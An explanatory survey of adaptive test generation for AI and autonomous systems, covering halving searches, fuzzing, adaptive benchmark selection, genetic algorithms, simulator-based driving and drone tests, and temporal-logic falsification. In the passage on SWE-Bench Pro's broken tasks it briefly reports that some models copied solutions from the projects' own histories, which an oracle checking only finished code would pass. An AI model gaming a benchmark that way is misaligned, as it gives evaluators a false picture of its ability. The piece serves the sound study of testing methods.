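# Generating new test cases from earlier test results in AI verification and validation

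## How earlier results can choose the next test

Engineers verify and validate a system before people rely on it. Verification means showing that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that it does its intended job in the conditions where people will use it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes roughly this distinction. It also notes that engineers can sometimes prove properties of a small neural network mathematically, but that a network with millions or billions of weights is generally too large for this. So engineers mostly test the system by running it on some inputs and using the results to draw conclusions about the inputs they did not run.

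A tester can write all the test cases in advance or use adaptive testing, in which earlier results influence which test cases come next. Adaptive methods differ considerably between aircraft software, cars, image classifiers and language models, but the same few terms can describe them all.

The *system under test* is whatever the tester is checking. For a car that brakes by itself when a pedestrian steps into the road, this could be the braking software running in a simulator or the complete car on a track. A *test case* is a scenario together with a way to judge the outcome. For example, a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, and the car must stop without touching anyone. The *oracle* makes that judgment, and may be a rule, a reference answer, a person or another model. The *test generator* is the algorithm, person or model that creates the next test case. The *feedback signal* is the information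 it gets from a run, which can be only a pass or fail, or a more detailed result such as the gap in metres between the bumper and the pedestrian. The *budget* is the number of runs, or the amount of computing time or money, available for testing.

### The test loop

These parts form a loop. The tester runs a test case, the oracle judges the outcome, an analysis step works out what the result implies, and the generator produces a new test case for the tester to run. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a general form of this loop for fuzzing, a branch of security testing in which a tool runs a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed. The paper's model fuzzer holds a set of configurations, each of which might be a starting file plus a rate at which to alter its bits. On each pass, the fuzzer schedules one configuration,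 generates test cases from it, runs the program on them, checks the runs with a bug oracle, updates the set of configurations based on the runs, and decides whether to continue. The update step makes the testing adaptive. Some fuzzers skip this step, such as Radamsa, which never changes its configurations, so the results of earlier tests don't affect its later inputs.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) summarizes the fuzzing loop in a few lines of pseudo-code. The fuzzer uses its record of earlier observations to choose a stored input and then to alter it. It adds the new input to the record only if the result is interesting compared with earlier ones. Adaptive methods differ largely in which results count as interesting. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026) still describes a similar cycle, in five phases, and identifies input generation as arguably the step that sets the upper limit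 on what a fuzzer can do.

### Sixty-three runs or six

Suppose the car fails to stop whenever the pedestrian steps out closer than some distance, and the tester knows only that this distance lies between 0 and 64 m. One plan is to test at every whole metre from 1 to 63. That takes 63 runs and places the threshold to within a metre. Halving takes six. The tester starts in the middle, at 32 m. If the car stops, the threshold must be lower; if the car hits the pedestrian, the threshold must be higher. Either way, one result eliminates half of the remaining range. With a true threshold of 23.4 m, the runs go like this:

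| Run | Pedestrian steps out at | Result | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 m | stops | 0 and 32 m |
| 2 | 16 m | hits | 16 and 32 m |
| 3 | 24 m | stops | 16 and 24 m |
| 4 | 20 m | hits | 20 and 24 m |
| 5 | 22 m | hits | 22 and 24 m |
| 6 | 23 m | hits | 23 and 24 m |

Six runs are enough because 2⁶ = 64. Doubling the range to 128 m would add one run for the halving tester and 64 for the metre-by-metre tester. Recording how far the car stops from the pedestrian could reduce the number of runs further. In run 1 the car stops 8.6 m short, so the tester can already place the threshold at 23.4 m, provided the car needs the same distance to stop wherever the pedestrian appears.

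The car might also fail when the pedestrian steps out between 50 and 52 m away, for example because one sensor hands over to another at about that range. Halving would miss this second pocket of failures. The car stopped at 32 m, so the tester discarded everything beyond 32 m and made all five later runs at shorter distances. (Halving would miss the pocket with any main threshold under 48 m.) The six results fit a single threshold perfectly, so they give no hint of a mistake. Halving is fast because it assumes there is only one threshold, and none of its runs check that assumption. The slow plan doesn't need the assumption and would have found the failures at 50, 51 and 52 m.

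Testers describe this as a conflict between exploration, which means testing where little is known, and exploitation, which means testing near failures already found. Runs 3 to 6 in the table are exploitation because they close in on the collision at 16 m. To explore as well, a tester could run 18 more tests, one every 2 m from 26 to 62 m except at 32 m. These would catch any pocket beyond 24 m that is at least 2 m wide. The runs at 50 and 52 m would fail, and two more, at 49 and 53 m, would locate the edges of the pocket to within a metre, bringing the total to 26 runs. Random testing could use fewer runs but might miss the pocket. Each random test between 24 and 64 m has a 1 in 20 chance of landing in it, so ten of them find it about 40% of the time. The best way to divide a budget between exploration and exploitation depends on the number and width of the pockets, which the tester does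 not know.

There is some evidence from fuzzing that using earlier results for this decision helps. Manès and colleagues report that Householder and Foote changed a fuzzer named BFF to prefer configurations that had found more bugs per run, instead of choosing among them at random. Over 5 million runs of ffmpeg, a video-processing program, the change led to 85% more unique crashes. Woo and colleagues then treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard mathematical model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and accounted for configurations yielding fewer new bugs the longer they are used. Their version found 1.5 times as many unique bugs as the existing BFF in the same time. These results support adaptive scheduling for finding bugs but don't show whether it helps for other purposes.

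### Generating a test and picking one from a bank

People also use "adaptive testing" in a narrower sense, to mean using earlier answers to choose the next question from a fixed bank. School and professional examiners have long done this and call it computerized adaptive testing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models with a system named ATLAS.

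ATLAS starts from the recorded answers of more than 3,000 models to existing benchmark questions, and fits a curve to each question:

$$p_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1 - c_i}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

Here $p_i(\theta)$ is the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones, and $c_i$ accounts for weak models that answer correctly anyway. ATLAS first assumes that a new model has an ability of 0 and asks the question with difficulty closest to 0. After each answer, it updates the ability estimate, ranks the unused questions by Fisher information (a measure of how much an answer would narrow the estimate), and asks one of the top five at random. It stops when the standard error of the estimate falls below a set limit, but always asks between 30 and 500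 questions.

The Fisher information of a question is $p_i'(\theta)^2 / [p_i(\theta)(1 - p_i(\theta))]$. If $c_i$ is zero, this simplifies to $a_i^2\,p_i(1 - p_i)$, which is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. ATLAS therefore does something close to halving, but with noisy answers, and it reduces the number of questions needed in a similar way. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with a bank of 5,600 questions, an average of 41 questions reproduced the ability estimate from the whole bank with a mean error of 0.157, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. A hundred random questions gave an error of 0.240.

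This is an efficient way to rank models, but it would be a poor way to look for failures, for the same reason that halving was. The method represents a model's ability as a single number and selects questions near that level. A strong model therefore sees few easy questions, and an easy question that it unaccountably gets wrong is the equivalent of the pocket at 50 m. Li and colleagues also remove questions that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time, because these do little to tell models apart, but a tester hunting for odd failures might want to keep them. Calibration can also become less accurate for newer models. On a science benchmark, with the strictest stopping rule, the mean error was 0.084 for a random split of the models, but 0.126 when the team calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones. No selection rule can find a failure that none of the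 questions in the bank would trigger, so finding one requires generating a new test.

### Three aims that need different tests

A tester may want to find a failure, to map where failures lie, or to estimate how often they occur in use. Corso and colleagues divide the work a little differently, with the search for the most likely failure as a task of its own and no separate heading for mapping. Their definition of the failure rate is the standard one:

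$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The formula gives the share of scenarios $\mathbf{x}$ whose outcome $f(\mathbf{x})$ violates the requirement $\psi$ when testers draw scenarios as often as they occur in the real environment and run them.

The raw failure rate in a set of tests estimates the rate on the road only if the tests sample distances as often as they occur in traffic. Suppose that when somebody steps out within 64 m of the car, the distance is under 23.4 m in 1 case in 100 and between 50 and 52 m in 3 cases in 100. The car fails in both ranges, so its true failure rate is 4%. But it failed in four of the six halving runs, or 67%, and would fail in 26 of the 63 evenly spaced runs, or 41%, because neither set of tests resembles traffic. A tester who drew 400 distances at their real frequencies would usually get an estimate between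 2% and 6%. However, only about four of those runs would fall inside 23.4 m, far too few to place the threshold within a metre. A tester who needed only one collision to show the engineers could have stopped after run 2.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, analyzed a version of this conflict for ordinary software. They compared debug testing, in which the tester looks where bugs seem likely, with operational testing, in which inputs occur as often as they do in real use. They judged each method by how reliable the program was after programmers had fixed every failure it found. Neither method is better in general. When a program has several separate regions of failing inputs, the method that finds more failures can leave the program less reliable than the other method would, because the failures it finds may hardly ever occur in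 real use. In the car example, even a perfect repair of the short-range fault would remove only a quarter of the failures.

Automated searches have a similar weakness. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods for finding individual failures tend to converge on one, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Importance weights (the probability of a test in normal use divided by the probability that the generator produces it) can correct an unbalanced set of tests, but they cannot make up for regions where the generator never produces a test.

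*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues, more optimistically, that a tester who concentrates on estimating the failure probability will also find failures and can then easily identify the most likely one, because estimating the probability involves building up the distribution of failures. This seems right, but it applies to a method that spreads its runs to cover the whole distribution from the start, often with the help of a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the outcome of tests not yet run. It doesn't justify estimating a failure rate from tests that were generated to find one failure.

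### Why AI systems make the problem harder

So far the scenario has had one variable. If we add five more (the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and direction, the light, and the wetness of the road) and each of the six has 64 settings, testing every combination takes 64⁶ runs, or about 69 billion. At one second each, that is nearly 2,200 years. Real scenarios also unfold over time, and every moment at which the pedestrian could do something else multiplies the possibilities again. Halving is also harder to apply to language models. It works for distance because 31 m and 33 m are neighbours on a line, so a result at one is evidence about the other. Sentences have no such obvious order, and a small change of wording can affect the result more than a large one.

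A test result counts as a failure only if it violates a specification. Frankl and colleagues define a specification as a set of permitted input-output pairs, and a program can do anything on an input that isn't in the specification and still meet it. Engineers can write down some requirements completely. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Nobody has a formula like that for considerate driving or sound medical advice. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the US Department of Defense, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) observe that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because they rest on an analogy with what a human would do.

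Then the same test can give different results on different days. Frankl and colleagues assumed that a repeated input always produces the same output. That fails for a language model that samples its words at random, and for a car in traffic that behaves unpredictably. Halving is fragile here, since one misleading result sends every later run into the wrong part of the range. If each run misleads with probability 10%, all six are right only 53% of the time. Running each test three times and going with the majority raises that to 84%, at triple the cost. (In practice the noise would be worst near the threshold, where the car sometimes stops and sometimes does not, and there the sensible question is how often it fails at a given distance.)

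The oracle can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes how hard it is to tell correct behaviour from incorrect, a job that falls to a person when no automatic oracle exists. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two errors: a miss, in which a faulty result passes, and a false alarm, in which a correct one fails. Both are common in tests of AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks for language models, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to tasks that are too strict, too vague or misleading. It adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. An oracle that checks only the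 finished code would pass those solutions.

Each such error spoils one result in a fixed list of tests, but in an adaptive loop it also affects the choice of later tests. After a false alarm, a generator that favours exploitation runs more tests around a failure that does not exist. After a miss at 51 m, it may not test near that value again.

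## Search guided by a score, since 1976

The halving tester used only whether the car stopped in time on each run. A run usually produces much more information, which a search can use. Miller and Spooner (1976) showed how in *Automatic Generation of Floating-Point Test Data*. They wanted inputs that would take a numerical program along a chosen path through its code, so they built a function that was negative while any condition on the path was unmet and positive once all of them held. A standard numerical optimizer repeatedly ran the program and adjusted the inputs to raise the function's value until it turned positive. Xanthakis and colleagues applied genetic algorithms to software testing in 1992, and in 2001 Harman and Jones named the wider field search-based software engineering.

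### Scoring a near miss

Suppose a program has a branch that runs only when the input x equals 42, and a tester wants a test that reaches it. If x can be any 32-bit integer, a random value has a chance of about 1 in 4.3 billion. Pass or fail is no help, because x = 43 and x = 2,000,000,000 both miss the branch and look the same. But the tester can add a line of code that records x just before the branch, and give each run the score |x − 42|. Now 43 scores 1 and the other value scores almost two billion, so the search has a direction to move in. A score like this, which measures how close a test came to the outcome sought, is a *fitness function*. (Most fuzzers use a different signal, a record of which parts of the code each run reached.)

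A simple search changes x by 1 in whichever direction lowers the score, then keeps going that way, doubling the step each time. When a step fails to lower the score, the search goes back to a step of 1. From x = 1,000, the search moves down through 999, 997 and 993, and its tenth step takes it from 489 to −23, which is past 42 but closer to it than 489. The next step raises the score, so the search reverses direction, climbs to 40, and reaches 42 on run 25.

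The method depends on the score changing gradually. If the programmer stores the answer to "is x equal to 42?" in a yes-or-no variable and branches on that variable, the value just before the branch is "no" for every x except one, and the search can only guess. A smooth score can also lead away from a failure. In the braking example, the gap between the bumper and the pedestrian shrinks as the pedestrian steps out closer to the car, so a search that follows the gap leads to the collisions below 23.4 m. A second set of failures starts at 50 m, but the score does not reveal it, because at 49 m the car still stops 25.6 m short.

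### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Changing one number at a time gets slow when a scenario has many numbers that interact. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of test cases and builds new ones out of the better ones. Suppose the tester varies both the car's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², and the score is the gap left when it stops. The population has four scenarios, A to D:

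| Scenario | Car's speed | Pedestrian steps out at | Gap when the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 km/h | 30 m | 16.7 m |
| B | 60 km/h | 35 m | 9.3 m |
| C | 50 km/h | 50 m | 31.0 m |
| D | 30 km/h | 20 m | 11.5 m |
| First child of B and D | 60 km/h | 20 m | collision |
| Second child, after mutation | 45 km/h | 35 m | 19.0 m |

The algorithm runs all four scenarios and scores them. It selects each parent by drawing two scenarios at random and keeping the one with the smaller gap, which is called tournament selection. Suppose B beats C and D beats A. The algorithm recombines B and D by swapping their distances, which gives one child at 60 km/h and 20 m and another at 30 km/h and 35 m. A random mutation then raises the second child's speed to 45 km/h. The algorithm runs both children, and the first ends in a collision with the pedestrian. It then pools parents and children and keeps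 the best four, the first child, B, D and A, as the next generation.

Neither parent scenario produced a collision. B contributed a high speed and D a short distance, and recombination worked because each of these values is partly dangerous on its own. It would work less well for a failure that needs one exact combination of values. Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describe selection as exploiting good results, and recombination and mutation as exploring. Mutation matters most once the population is nearly uniform, because swapping values between near-identical scenarios produces almost nothing new.

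### Spreading tests out

A fitness function needs a measure of closeness to failure, but many programs return only a right or wrong answer. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, proposed a method that uses only the inputs of earlier tests that passed. The generator draws several random candidates, measures the distance from each to its nearest earlier test, and runs the one with the greatest distance. Suppose the car has stopped safely at 26, 40 and 44 m and the generator draws 30, 42 and 58 m. These candidates are 4, 2 and 14 m from their nearest earlier tests, so the generator runs 58 m. The reasoning is that failing inputs tend to lie close together, as do passing ones, so a test near a passing one is less likely to fail.

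On twelve published numerical programs with errors planted in them, the method needed up to about 50% fewer tests than ordinary random testing to reach the first failure. Spreading tests out can reduce the number needed by at most about half. Random testing between 24 and 64 m takes 20 tries on average to hit the 2 m pocket. A tester who knew the pocket's width could test once every 2 m, in random order, and would still need 10.5 tries on average.

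Arcuri and Briand (2011) criticized the method in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* They pointed out that the evidence for it came from simulations, or from programs that failed far more often than real ones do. When failures are rare, the generator has to run many tests before it finds a failure, and it compares each new candidate with all the earlier tests. In an experiment with 3,727 deliberately altered programs and nearly ten trillion tests, they found the method highly inefficient once they counted the time for these comparisons. On a short program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when they ignored computing time and compared small test sets of equal size, adaptive random testing did only slightly better than random testing.

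The objection about computing time is much weaker for systems that run in a simulator. With ten candidates per test, n tests require about 5n² comparisons. A program that fails once in a million inputs might need a million tests and so five trillion comparisons, when running the tests could take a few seconds. But 200 drone simulations need only 200,000 comparisons, which take negligible time compared with the 4 to 5 minutes that Humeniuk and Khomh report for each simulation. Later variants of the method also compare candidates with only a limited number of earlier tests. The other part of the objection still holds, because halving the number of tests is a modest gain if failures are very rare, and a good fitness function can do far better. For cars and drones, distance between tests has therefore mostly been added to a score, to stop a search from filling its population with copies of one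 scenario.

### Turning roads and drone missions into numbers

A simulator records where everything is at each moment, so it can supply a score for almost any physical requirement. Humeniuk and Khomh write a requirement as a signal $s_i(t)$ that must always stay above a limit $\epsilon_i$. The score is the smallest margin in the whole run:

$$\rho_i = \min_t s_i(t) - \epsilon_i$$

If a drone must stay more than 1.5 m from every obstacle and its closest approach is 2.3 m, its margin is 0.8 m. If its closest approach is 1.2 m, the margin is −0.3 m and the run fails. With several requirements, a run's score is its smallest margin, and the search looks for the run with the lowest score.

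The scenario also has to become a list of numbers that a genetic algorithm can cut up and alter. Humeniuk and Khomh describe a road as 17 curvature values, one after another, which a program converts into points and joins with a smooth curve. Neighbouring values can't differ by more than a set amount, and the road must stay on the map, must not cross itself and must not bend too sharply. The score is the largest share of the car that leaves its lane, and the test fails if this exceeds 85%. A drone mission is a list of 19 numbers. One gives the number of boxes in the drone's way, up to three, and each box has six more for its position, length, width, height and rotation. The boxes must not overlap or block the route completely. (GenBo, a tool for driving software, varies the car's own position, heading and speed instead.)

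Both tasks come from tool competitions, in which research groups submit test generators to compete on the same system with the same oracle and budget. In the 2024 competition, each generator had 200 simulations for the drone task. The competitions have also measured variety, because a generator can otherwise find many failures easily by making tiny changes to one failing test. A common measure is the average distance between a generator's failing tests. In 2024, TUMB had one of the best results on the drone task, and RIGAA and CRAG were finalists in the self-driving car contest.

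### Traffic that can change completely

Other traffic is harder to encode than a road, because every vehicle and pedestrian needs a believable path. Early tools simplified the problem. AsFault generated roads without other traffic and removed duplicates by counting the road segments two tests shared. AV-Fuzzer put two other vehicles around the car but kept the car in a single lane. Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) explain in *SCENORITA* that AV-Fuzzer's genetic algorithm treats a whole scenario as one individual, so recombination moves whole vehicles between scenarios without altering them. The same vehicles start from the same places throughout the search, and someone has to set 12 values by hand for each type of scenario.

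Huai and colleagues' own tool, scenoRITA, represents each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian as an individual with nine genes: an identification number, start, destination, length, width, height, speed, type, and whether it moves. A scenario groups 10 to 30 of these individuals around one car. Recombination swaps a stretch of genes between two road users in the same scenario. This can produce a pedestrian moving at 50 km/h, in which case scenoRITA replaces the speed with a random one between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h. Changing a start or destination can also leave a vehicle without a legal route, so the tool checks for this with path-finding methods like those in the driving software and corrects the positions if necessary.

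scenoRITA tested the planning part of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Its search uses five scores, each with a matching oracle. A scenario fails if Apollo collides, exceeds the speed limit by more than 8 km/h, spends more than 5 seconds straddling two lanes, or accelerates or brakes harder than 4 m/s². No single scenario is likely to score best on all five, so scenoRITA uses NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for optimizing several scores at once. NSGA-II ranks one candidate above another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. When this rule doesn't separate two candidates, NSGA-II selects the one with fewer similar candidates.

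The collision oracle leaves out crashes in which another vehicle runs into the back of Apollo or hits it while changing lanes. This exclusion greatly affects the results. In one 12-hour run, AV-Fuzzer generated 570 scenarios with 190 collisions. The other vehicle hit Apollo from behind in 69 collisions and changed lanes recklessly in the other 121. Huai and colleagues judged that none of the 190 revealed a fault in Apollo. A score that rewards closeness readily produces such crashes, because the simplest way to bring another car close to Apollo is to make that car drive badly.

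To remove duplicates, scenoRITA groups violations that look alike at the moment they begin. For a collision, it compares Apollo's position and speed, the side of the car that was hit, and the type, size and speed of the other road user. This reduced 5,617 violations to 1,146. Three of the researchers checked the groups by hand in 10 of the 30 experiments and agreed with the grouping. Only 62 of the 1,146 violations were collisions. Another 565 were lane changes that took longer than the team's 5-second limit, so the total depends heavily on that limit.

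On a map of San Francisco, five 12-hour runs of scenoRITA found 431 unique violations, while five runs of AV-Fuzzer found 7. Much of this difference comes from speed. scenoRITA ran several scenarios at once in a lightweight simulator that comes with Apollo and completed about 408 an hour, compared with 44 for AV-Fuzzer. But scenoRITA still found more unique violations per thousand scenarios, about 18 compared with about 3, plausibly because its scenarios reached all 91 junctions on the map and AV-Fuzzer's reached none.

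The comparison with AutoFuzz, another earlier tool, is much less convincing. On a small map, scenoRITA found 305 unique violations and AutoFuzz found 37. But AutoFuzz could not run for longer than an hour at a time, so its five runs took 5 hours in total, while scenoRITA's took 60. AutoFuzz therefore found 7.4 unique violations an hour and scenoRITA found 5.1. A fair comparison would use only the first hour of each run, when scenoRITA may well have found more than 5.1, because new violations become scarcer as a run goes on.

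### Searching a learned set of tests

All of these searches work directly on the numbers that describe a scenario, which can be awkward. To turn a left bend into a right one, a search may have to change many of the 17 curvature values together, and many of the roads in between will be harmless or invalid. Humeniuk and Khomh propose RILaST, a method that instead searches numbers a neural network has learned from examples. In one of their demonstrations, changing a single learned number smoothly turned a left bend into a right one.

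The network is a variational autoencoder, which has two halves. An encoder turns a test $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder turns the code back into a test. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the test from its code. The second penalizes codes that stray from a standard bell curve, which encourages nearby codes to decode to similar tests and lets the search start from codes drawn at random from it. The codes have as many numbers as the original tests, 17 for a road and 19 for a drone mission, because shorter codes generally made the reconstructions less accurate.

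The choice of training examples matters at least as much as the network. Humeniuk and Khomh ran a genetic algorithm 50 times without a simulator, scoring each test with a quick estimate of its difficulty. For roads this was the sharpest bend, and for drones the length of the route that a path planner found around the boxes. The final populations gave them 10,000 training examples that were already fairly difficult. A second genetic algorithm then searched the network's learned codes, decoding each one into a road or mission and running it in the full simulator.

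The team ran each method at least ten times, with 200 simulations per run for drones and two hours per run for roads. On roads, RILaST found about 3 times more failures than AmbieGen, an earlier tool from the same group, 3.5 times more than CRAG and 3.7 times more than RIGAA, with no significant loss of variety. On drones, it found 4.6 times more than the same genetic algorithm working on the original numbers. The paper's headline claim of 3 to 4.6 times more failures than baseline approaches comes from these results, but the other three drone comparisons fall outside that range. RILaST found 12.2 times more failures than random search but only 59% more than AmbieGen, and TUMB found about a third more than RILaST. TUMB's failures were much more alike, as the average distance between them was 2.35 times lower, so the better tool depends on whether the tester wants many failures or different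 ones.

Humeniuk and Khomh also trained a version of the network on random tests. Searching this version's codes found 71% more failures on roads than searching the original numbers, but had no clear advantage on drones. When the network was trained on difficult tests instead, searching its codes found about 4.1 times as many failures as searching the original numbers on roads, and 3.6 times as many on drones. So most of the benefit, and nearly all of it on drones, comes from training on tests that the quick stand-in scores rate as difficult. How the scores are used also matters, because AmbieGen uses the same ones to choose which tests to simulate in full and still found fewer failures.

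The comparisons leave out RILaST's preparation time. Generating the training tests took 4.7 hours for drones and 0.9 hours for roads, and training the network took about 9 minutes. For drones, this is modest compared with the more than 13 hours that 200 simulations take. For roads, it adds about an hour to a two-hour budget, though a tester could reuse the network in later runs. The decoder sometimes produces overlapping boxes or roads that bend too sharply, and a quick check has to catch these before simulation.

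### When simulators disagree

A search relies on its simulator's results, even when they are wrong. When Huai and colleagues reran AutoFuzz, they could not reproduce its published results and traced many collisions to the simulator it depended on. Objects flickered in and out of Apollo's view. When the researchers bypassed Apollo's perception and used the simulator's own list of objects, the list left out pedestrians, so Apollo had no data about them and drove into them. A search that rewards collisions will home in on defects like this one because they easily produce good scores.

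Two simulators can also disagree when neither has an obvious defect. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a low-fidelity simulator and a high-fidelity one, which takes more computation. The high-fidelity simulators model physics in detail and, for one of the two driving systems, also imitate its laser sensor. The low-fidelity simulators use simplified motion and, for that same system, give the software perfect knowledge of its surroundings. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

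These figures overstate how well the simulators agree on failures, because most of the matches were scenarios that passed in both. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. On the team's figures, no more than about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other. It is unclear whether the simulator that needs less computation more often misses failures or reports false ones. Sorokin and colleagues write that it more often misses them, but the precision and recall they report imply the opposite.

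Their tool, SimFusion, tries to predict these disagreements. It trains a classifier on the scenarios that have run in both simulators, to estimate the probability that the two will agree on a new one. If the estimate is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the cheap simulator, and otherwise it runs in the costly one. The rest is an ordinary NSGA-II search. The team compared it with searches that used only one simulator, and with a search that used a surrogate model to predict scores and skipped the simulation when the prediction was clear enough. Each method had six runs on each of three tasks, and the team counted only failures that also occurred in the costly simulator. (That simulator is still a simulator, so these may not all be failures on a real road.) The average numbers of failures per run were:

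| Task and time per run | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Another car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Lane change on a highway, 6 hours | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Across the three tasks, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate model. In the cutting-in task, the search with the fast simulator alone ran about 600 tests per run, nearly twice the average for any search with the slow simulator alone, but its verdicts were so unreliable that the check confirmed none of the failures it reported.

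SimFusion found more failures mainly because a larger share of its tests failed, not because faster runs left time for more tests. In the braking task, it ran only 14% more tests than a search using the slower simulator alone, but the share that failed rose from about 20% to 60%. In the cutting-in task, it ran slightly fewer tests. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, but when they replaced it with a random choice of simulator, SimFusion's lead over that version was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. If the 17% applies to the braking task, random mixing would have found about 211 failures per run, still far more than the 76 found with the slower simulator alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from mixing simulators at all. The reason is unclear, but one possibility is that scores from both simulators go into the same ranking, so mixing changes which scenarios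 survive to the next generation.

Collecting the classifier's training data, by running the Autoware Mini scenarios in both simulators, took 7.4 hours. Spread over six braking runs, this raises SimFusion's time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the 99 seconds for the surrogate model with its own training included. For a single 3-hour run, though, the time per failure would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the slower simulator with no preparation. SimFusion therefore makes sense for repeated testing of the same system, provided that the classifier remains accurate as the system changes.

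Finding more failures doesn't necessarily give a better picture of where the system fails. The team sorted the braking failures into groups of similar ones, and SimFusion's failures covered 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the slower simulator alone. But SimFusion's failures were spread much less evenly, so a large part of the 247 probably fell into a few groups. SimFusion also missed some failures. When the team used the slower simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster one, 20% failed in the braking task and 16% in the lane-change task. A tester who only wants failures to fix can accept these misses, but one who wants to map the safe region would also have to rerun the scenarios that passed.

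## Searching simulations for likely failures, since 2010

The searches in the last section mostly scored a run by one or two hand-picked quantities, such as the gap between the car and the pedestrian. But requirements for vehicles and aircraft often combine several quantities and specify when things must happen. Engineers write them as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually, within 5 seconds". *Falsification* turns such a formula into a score and searches for an input that makes the system violate the requirement. This score, the run's *robustness value*, is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it.

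In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) trace the idea of minimizing this value to a 2010 paper by Donzé and Maler. They cite S-TaLiRo, a tool from 2011, as an example that uses a general-purpose optimizer to minimize it.

### From a formula to a number

Take the rule "always stay more than 5 m away", and a run in which the simulator records the distance once a second:

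| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 14.0 m | 9.5 m | 6.2 m | 5.8 m | 7.1 m | 9.0 m |
| Margin over 5 m | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, as Humeniuk and Khomh's score for drones does, so the robustness value is 0.8 and the run passes.

The other operators allow longer rules. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its time window, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. Suppose a second rule requires the distance to exceed 8 m at least once in every stretch of two seconds. The largest margins over 8 m in the stretches that start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 s are 6.0, 1.5, −0.9 and 1.0. "Always" then takes the smallest of these, −0.9, so the run that passed the 5 m rule violates this one.

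An optimizer then lowers the robustness value from run to run. S-TaLiRo can use simulated annealing, which changes the current test at random and keeps the change if the value falls. The car from the first section needs 23.4 m to stop, so under the 5 m rule its robustness value is the distance in metres at which the pedestrian steps out, minus 28.4. A search that starts at 40 m gets a value of 11.6. It tries 34 m, gets 5.6 and keeps the change. It then tries 37 m, which raises the value by 3. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse test, here with probability $e^{-3/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The probability is 47% at $T = 4$ and only 5% at $T = 1$. Accepting worse tests early on lets the search leave a local minimum that doesn't lead to a failure. If the search rejects 37 m and tries 27 m, the value is −1.4, which means the test violates the rule.

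Mixed units can mislead the optimizer. Suppose a requirement limits both a vehicle's speed and its engine's revolutions per minute, and a run has margins of 5 km/h and 200 rpm. Joining the two limits with "and" gives a score of 5, the smaller number. The search gets no information about the engine until the engine comes within 5 rpm of its limit, although the 200 rpm margin may already be closer to a violation. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, call this the scale problem and describe a tool, ForeSee, that avoids it by choosing one part of the formula at a time to score.

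### The most probable path to a failure

Lee and colleagues point out that failures are almost always reachable in traffic, because an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment and leave no time to react. A search for the lowest robustness value can return that crash, even though it may not be worth knowing about. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and others introduced in 2015, instead looks for the most probable path to a failure.

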